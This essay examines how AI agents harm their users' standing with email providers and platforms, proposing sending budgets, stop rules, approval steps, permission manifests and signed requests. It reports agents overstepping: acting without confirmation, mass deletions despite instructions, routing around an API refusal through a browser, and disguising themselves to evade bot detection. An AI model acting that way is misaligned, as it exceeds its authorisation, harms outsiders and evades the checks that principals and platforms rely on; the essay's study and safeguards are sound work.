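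In the model, weak motivation is a low weight $w$, and blindness is an expected drop $\hat{\delta}$ that is too small. The agent's choice depends on their product, so seeing it email everyone doesn't show which one was too low. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to change one at a time. Researchers could give the agent either the domain's current complaint rate or an instruction to protect the domain, but not both. None of the studies above did this for account standing, but some of their results are relevant.

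Several results support the objection. Kovalenko and Redchych explicitly told a model to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, but in one set of tests it still carried out 94 deletions and sends without confirmation. Versions of the model they trained with effect labels in the tool descriptions were only slightly better at asking for confirmation when using unfamiliar tools. The model had only four billion parameters, so a leading model might well do better.

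Leading models also ignored a plain instruction, though less often. In SABench, the prompt told them to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. They could see two emails with the same subject, so hidden information wasn't the cause. A stricter confirmation policy, tested on 115 tasks, cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models but lowered their success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

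The software around the model also affects how often it oversteps. In Qu and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands. The model presumably had the same knowledge in both, but OpenHands tends to stop and ask before continuing.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. With the model GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, removing a paragraph about what the user had consented to raised the rate from 0.0% to 17.1% across 76 paired scenarios. That paragraph both described the boundaries and reminded the agent to respect them, so removing it could have weakened either the agent's knowledge of the boundaries or its motivation to respect them. In the larger set of 500 scenarios, where other features varied too, the difference between the least and most explicit prompts was only about 3 percentage points.

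There is some evidence that telling a model about a consequence can change its behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models produced worse work when the prompt said that the result would benefit a harmful cause. Judges preferred that work in 40.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. But models had probably been trained to oppose the causes used in the study, and a furniture maker's complaint rate is unlikely to provoke the same reaction.

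In the benchmarks, agents damaged things they could see, so making standing visible would not be enough by itself. Visibility may still be necessary, but the benchmarks barely test this because the thing at risk was already visible to the agent in almost every case. Li's study suggests that visibility does matter, since agents there wrongly repeated actions when they couldn't see the outcome.

Weak motivation or poor instructions seem to better explain the furniture maker's case. Anyone familiar with the published rules could have predicted trouble from 400 cold emails, and an instruction to protect the domain might well have stopped the campaign. The same instruction would have helped the ten sales sessions much less, because each sent only 100 messages, most saw no complaint, and none could tell how close the other nine had already brought the company to the limit.

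## Ways to limit the damage before it happens

The messages from the ten sales sessions needed to be counted together, outside any one session. A small program between the agents and the mail server can do this and block further messages once the company reaches its daily limit. It works even if the agents have no information about sender reputation.

### A daily sending budget

Suppose a firm sends 4,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts and draws 2 complaints, a rate of 0.05%. Its agent wants to write to people who don't know the firm, and 1% of them will complain. Let $N$ be the usual volume, $C$ the usual number of complaints, $p$ the complaint rate of the agent's mail and $t$ the rate the firm wants to stay below. The number of messages $x$ that brings the total exactly to $t$ is

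$$\frac{C + p\,x}{N + x} = t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{tN - C}{p - t}$$

For Google's recommended 0.1%, this gives 2/0.009, or about 222 extra messages. For the 0.3% limit, it gives 10/0.007, or about 1,428. But the firm can't safely send that many, because 1,000 extra messages would bring it to 5,000 a day, where Google permanently classifies it as a bulk sender. The complaint rate would then be only 0.24%, so a program that monitored only that rate wouldn't stop the firm from reaching 5,000.

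The result depends heavily on how unwelcome the agent's mail is:

| Complaint rate of the agent's mail | Extra messages before 0.1% | Extra messages before 0.3% | Extra messages before 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 222 | 1,428 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 105 | 588 | 1,000 |

These are averages, and the actual number of complaints on a given day can be higher. Even if the firm's own mail draws exactly two complaints, 222 messages from the agent have a 38% chance of drawing three or more, which would push the day's rate above 0.1%. With 100 messages, the chance is about 8%, so a careful firm would start nearer that number.

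The main weakness is that nobody knows $p$ before sending. A crude cap can also hold up order confirmations because the agent has used up the allowance on strangers, so the firm should set a separate limit for first contacts. The downside is mostly delay. At 100 a day, the furniture maker's 400 emails would take four days.

Some companies sell this kind of control. In *The firewall between your AI agent and your sending reputation*, Deepak describes the version at Mails.ai, which provides email for agents. Its software scores each message for the risk of a complaint, drops messages to addresses that have bounced or to people who have unsubscribed or complained, and slows any sender whose volume suddenly jumps. Another program checks senders every 15 minutes and suspends any whose complaint rate has reached 0.3% or whose bounce rate has reached 5%.

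Deepak gives no figures on how well this works. Checking every 15 minutes helps with bounces, but Gmail's complaint figures can take a day or more to appear. Mails.ai bans cold outreach, so the furniture maker could not send any cold emails there.

### Stopping at the first refusal

An agent should also stop before its budget runs out if it receives a permanent mail error, a notice that cites the terms of service or a page with instructions for agents to leave. It should end that line of work and tell its principal. It should not continue with a substitute, such as another API key, a second account or a different mail server. Google says its delivery errors indicate whether it is limiting the IP address or the domain. If it is limiting the domain, moving to another server only spreads the problem.

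In September 2026, Amazon began showing a popup to customers who sent Muse, Meta's assistant, to its store. It said that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Until then, a shopper could plausibly say they hadn't known this. If an agent closes the popup and carries on, the shopper loses that excuse, perhaps without ever seeing the message. The agent should instead pass the exact wording on to the shopper.

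Sending a small first batch and then waiting gives refusals time to arrive before the rest of the messages go out. Suppose the furniture maker's agent writes to 20 of its 400 addresses and waits two days. If a tenth of the addresses are wrong, the batch has an 88% chance of producing at least one bounce. It is a much poorer test of complaints, because if 1% of recipients complain, the chance that any of the 20 will is only 18%.

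Strict stop rules leave some tasks unfinished for no good reason. One mistyped address shouldn't end a mailing to old customers, so a firm might let the agent continue after one bounce but not after three. No stop rule helps when mail goes to the spam folder, because the agent doesn't receive a bounce.

### Using the official interface

An agent is less likely to look like an intruder if it uses a service's API, where one exists. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) say in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that APIs are nearly always preferable to clicking through pages, because they break less often and give both sides a clearer record. API providers have usually set limits in advance, so an agent that exceeds them is more likely to get an error than a suspension.

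APIs can cost money and take time to set up, and many sites have no API or one that lacks some of the website's functions. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* explains that Muse connects to a public API where one exists and otherwise operates the service through a browser, a practice Amazon objects to.

An agent can do damage when it uses a browser to make a request that an API has just refused, as the agent on X did when it typed its rejected reply into a browser. Using a browser may be fine if the website has no API and its terms allow agents. A developer can prevent the workaround by making the software record why an API call failed and allow the browser only when no API exists.

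### Approval before writing to strangers

A good time for a human check is before an agent first contacts strangers, since they are the most likely to complain. Approving 400 emails one at a time, at 30 seconds each, would take the furniture maker's owner three hours and 20 minutes. Approving the recipient list, the wording and the daily limit together might take ten minutes.

How the agent asks for approval matters as much as getting it. An owner who reads "Shall I email 400 suppliers for prices?" will probably say yes, but might answer differently if the agent explained that it had copied the addresses from websites, that none of the recipients knew the company, and that about four of them would probably report the email as spam. A person who reads the draft can also catch tricks that Google warns against, such as putting "Re:" in the subject line of a message that isn't a reply.

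Approval doesn't make an agent's mail more welcome, and it doesn't satisfy a platform that objects to agents in general. Amazon blocked Muse even though Muse asks its user to confirm purchases and a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything it sends to the internet.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to agree on a scope before working autonomously, including which side effects are acceptable and when to ask for approval. It also tells them to keep side effects small, especially ones that are hard to reverse. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to exercise "special caution about potentially destructive actions", stay within what its principals have authorised, and not harm or deceive outsiders on their behalf.

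These rules are general, so a model still has to work out that four spam reports are a side effect and that a domain's reputation is slow to repair. The principal's interests can also seem to conflict. The furniture maker wants quotes today and invoices that get read next week, but has mentioned only the quotes.

Anthropic acknowledges that asking too often also has drawbacks. It suggests that on long tasks Claude look for ways to ask a person a question and keep working in the meantime. In SABench, the benchmark of office tasks, a stricter confirmation policy reduced unauthorised changes but left more tasks unfinished.

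Frequent questions also tire the person who answers them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent takes 100 actions a day that affect outsiders, and its owner would want to stop five of them. If the agent asks about all 100, the owner may soon start clicking "yes" without reading, and catch only one of the five. If it asks only about the ten that seem riskiest, and four of the five are among them, an attentive owner might catch all four. This depends on the agent being able to tell which actions are risky. But a new mailing to strangers is easy to recognise and fairly rare, so asking about it is a small interruption compared with having invoices go to spam folders for weeks.

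### Separate domains and accounts

A company can also give its agent a separate domain or account, so that most of the damage from a mistake stays there. If a faulty loop sends the same message 50 times, the reputation of the domain the company uses to send invoices should suffer less.

A new domain, however, has no reputation and no invoices to dilute complaints about the agent's mail. In the budget example, the firm could absorb about 222 unwelcome messages a day because its 4,000 ordinary ones drew so few complaints. On a separate domain, the same 222 messages would have a complaint rate of 1%, more than three times Google's limit, and sending fewer would not lower the rate. A separate domain therefore helps contain accidents in mail that people mostly want, but it can't make a cold campaign safe.

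Providers may connect the two identifiers anyway, for example through a shared payment profile. Some services connect them deliberately. At Mails.ai, each agent has its own reputation score, but if a customer's overall complaint or bounce rate crosses the limit, all of that customer's agents stop. A banned sender also loses verified status for every agent it runs.

Running an agent from a separate domain becomes evasion when the company changes domains to escape a penalty. A furniture maker can openly run its agent from a second domain that shows the company's name and address. If it abandons that domain after a blocklisting, buys a third and continues the same campaign, it is behaving like a snowshoe spammer, and a provider that notices will have good reason to distrust everything connected with the company. A simple safeguard is to prevent the agent from registering new domains or opening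 new accounts.

### Pacing that spares others and pacing that hides

Slowing an agent down can protect the other party or deceive it. Suppose one agent sends a timber yard's website one request every ten seconds because the site is slow, and another waits a random time between requests, moves the cursor in human-looking curves and changes its IP address every 20 pages. Both may request the same number of pages an hour. The first agent's pace would still make sense if the timber yard knew about it, but the second agent's tricks only serve to hide its activity from the yard.

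A disguised agent can avoid detection for a while, but its violations still accumulate on its user's account. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents can now avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away. If an agent stays hidden for six months, the platform can still find six months of violations by searching its old logs when its detection improves. The stealth modes that Fayolle and colleagues tested often made agents easier to recognise.

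Concealment also makes the violation look deliberate. A user whose agent openly worked too fast can apologise and set a limit. If the agent faked human behaviour, the user's claim not to have known this was forbidden is hard to believe, even when the agent's developer turned the disguise on by default. Disguising an agent is therefore a greater danger to the user's standing than letting it work openly, although an agent that doesn't disguise its pace may be blocked sooner.

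### Someone who stays after the task

Much of the damage appears after the agent has finished, so somebody has to be responsible for looking. For a small company, a calendar like this would catch a good deal:

| When | What to check | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | Bounces, refusals and account notices | Wrong addresses, rate limits, technical faults |
| Two or three days later | Complaint figures from Google and Yahoo | Recipients who didn't want the mail |
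| A week later | Whether customers are answering ordinary mail | Invoices in spam folders |
| Every month | Card disputes and messages from the payment provider | Late deliveries, wrong promises |

The person needs the authority to stop a campaign and a log of what each session sent, where the addresses came from and who approved the mailing. Without the log, they may see a high complaint rate and not know which campaign to stop. Notices should go to an address at a different provider from the company's main email, so that the person can still read them if the main inbox is locked.

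A scheduled program can do much of the checking, and an agent on Mails.ai can look up its own reputation score, though this is Mails.ai's estimate and Gmail's may differ. Monitoring mainly helps prevent a second bad campaign, and it can't reveal a record that the other party keeps secret.

### Permission manifests

A principal can take all the steps described so far alone. Other proposals need websites to cooperate, first by stating clearly what agents may do. Sites can already use robots.txt, a file introduced in 1994, to list the parts that automated visitors should avoid. Major search engines generally obey it, but nothing forces them to.

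Robots.txt doesn't suit shopping agents well. When Amazon blocked Muse, the company's robots.txt file disallowed 99 named agents entirely. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Muse was not among them, because Meta had published no name for it that a site could put in the file. Robots.txt also can't express a rule such as "you may ask for a quote, but only twice a day".

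Marro and colleagues propose a second file, agent-permissions.json, that could. A site publishes it at a standard address, and an agent reads it before acting. In the proposed format, a timber yard might write:

```
{
  "verb": "submit_form",
  "selector": "#quote-request",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "human_in_the_loop": true,
    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 2, "window_seconds": 86400 }
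  }
}
```

This lets an agent submit the quote form at most twice in 24 hours, with a person's approval. The browser software can check the rule before each click and block anything the rule forbids, so compliance doesn't depend on the language model's judgment. The file can also list available APIs and include guidelines in ordinary language, for example that agents must not send direct messages to users. The model has to interpret those guidelines, and a hostile site could use them to give it malicious instructions, so the agent should treat them as untrusted text.

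Such files would have shown the furniture maker which timber yards welcome enquiries. They would not protect the company from an agent that ignores them, because the proposal leaves enforcement to each site. Marro and colleagues have built a Python library that helps agents follow the rules and a tool that writes the file for a site, but they report no adoption by major sites or agent developers. They expect the proposal to appeal more to shops and booking services than to sites that depend on advertising.

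### Graded rate limits

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that sites slow agents down instead of shutting them out. Each request would carry labels identifying the agent, the kind of user it represents and its purpose, such as personal use or training an AI model. An agent acting for an anonymous user would get free access at a limited rate, and one acting for a subscriber would get the subscriber's access. Companies that collect training data would negotiate a licence. Sites would set the limits themselves and block only malicious behaviour.

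This would make some losses of standing more like running out of quota, where the agent gets an error, waits and tries again. The weak point is the stated purpose, because an operator can sign a request cryptographically without proving that a visit for "personal use" isn't really collecting training data. A site would still have to watch what the agent does. The scheme is a design, and Bandara and colleagues do not report any site using it.

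### Signed requests

Signed requests have got further. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a draft standard, often called Web Bot Auth, under the Internet Engineering Task Force. It works in four steps:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
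3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can recognise that operator's agents on later visits and allow, slow or block them.

The signature covers at least the name of the website and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. Someone who copies a request could reuse it at the same site until the signature expires, unless the agent also signs details such as the exact page.

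A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed the request. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless, that a user authorised it, or who that user is. Meunier and Major also acknowledge that an operator can abandon one web address and start again at another. The system is for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents.

Several large companies already sign agents' requests or check the signatures. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* lists signatures as a way to verify bots and agents, and Castle's *how to authenticate openai operator requests using http message signatures* shows how a site can check a signed request from OpenAI's agent. The makers of Goose, an open-source agent, and Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI applications, endorsed the system in a Cloudflare announcement. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal website, Amazon's web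 firewall and the hosting company Vercel also check signatures, and Google is experimenting with signing. None of these sources measures what share of agents sign their requests or whether signing protects their users' accounts.

Honest identification may put an agent at a disadvantage for now. In Fayolle and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT Agent identified itself and got stuck at Cloudflare's Turnstile, while OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome got past every defence. A signature also makes all of an operator's customers share a reputation. If one customer's agent misbehaves, a site may block the operator's web address, which would shut out everyone else who uses that agent.

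### The dispute over access

Signatures let a site identify its visitors, but people disagree about whether the site may then turn them away. In the leading case, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, and Perplexity had not labelled the assistant so that Amazon could recognise and block it. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the store while the case continued.

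An appeals court overturned that order on August 4. It was the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents may use online platforms for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that federal hacking law punishes a person who gains entry to a computer, that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, and that the user entered Amazon's store, using the assistant as a tool. The court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

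Amazon relied on those terms when it blocked Muse, and it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity at about the same time. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on December 1 a judge dismissed parts of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

Pattison and colleagues argue that a person who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The person claims no new right by doing so, and shopping through an agent is like choosing a different browser. A site may have a fair reason to stop a customer from lending an account to a friend who might otherwise have paid, but an agent would never have been a customer. Banning agents also hurts people who can't afford a human assistant to compare prices or challenge unfair charges.

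On this view, a site may restrict agents only if it has evidence of a concrete risk, and it must address that risk in the least restrictive way, without doing more harm than good. A site with overloaded servers could limit the rate of requests, but it could not ban all outside agents to protect its own agents. Amazon's motives are open to question because it earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025 and runs its own shopping agents.

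Platforms have reason to want agents to identify themselves, because an agent that hides what it is is harder to tell from a thief who has the customer's password. Amazon objects that Meta's Muse assistant doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. But Amazon can't easily check that, and a breach that exposed the stored logins would compromise many Amazon accounts at once.

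Agents also put more load on platforms, which have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. Agents can also overwhelm human moderators. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles. Volunteers spotted it, and Wikipedia banned it after it admitted to being an AI. Volunteers might not be able to handle hundreds of such agents. Finally, platforms own their servers, and US law imposes no general duty to help a competitor.

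Pattison and colleagues, like Amazon, accept limits on fraud and excessive load and want agents to identify themselves. The two sides disagree about whether a service may freely refuse an agent that is honest, careful and authorised by its user. Amazon thinks the service should decide whether to work with the agent, as a restaurant does with a delivery app. Pattison and colleagues would make the service justify a refusal.

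Pattison and colleagues seem to have the better argument when an agent identifies itself and makes ordinary purchases, since the shop can limit or block it if something goes wrong. The evidence of harm in the Perplexity case was also thin. The court noted that only one of the security risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The platforms' case is much stronger when an undisclosed agent can move money or use stored passwords.

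### Who should bear the lost standing

Suppose a shopper uses Muse to order printer ink, and Amazon restricts her account. If users have a right to delegate tasks to agents, Amazon has penalized her for using that right and should restore her account unless it can show a concrete risk. If Amazon has the right to refuse all agents, the restriction is easier to defend, provided she saw a warning and continued anyway.

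Neither view justifies penalising her for Muse's failure to identify itself, because Meta made that choice and she can't change it. The penalty should fall on Muse, for example by blocking the agent but not her account. But if she tells an agent to place 50 orders and falsely report them all as missing, the bad record should be hers, whichever side is right about access.

The August ruling makes this division harder. It treats the user as the one who enters the site, which shields the agent's developer from a claim under hacking law. The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading of that law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But platforms can still enforce their terms of service, which bind the customer. Search Engine Journal observes that Amazon's three complaints about Muse all concern Meta's conduct, while the agreement Amazon is enforcing is with the shopper.

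Signed requests would let platforms respond more fairly, because a site could block the operator's web address and leave the customer's account untouched. If a developer conceals its agent, the account may be the only thing the site can reliably identify, so the site can end up penalizing the user.
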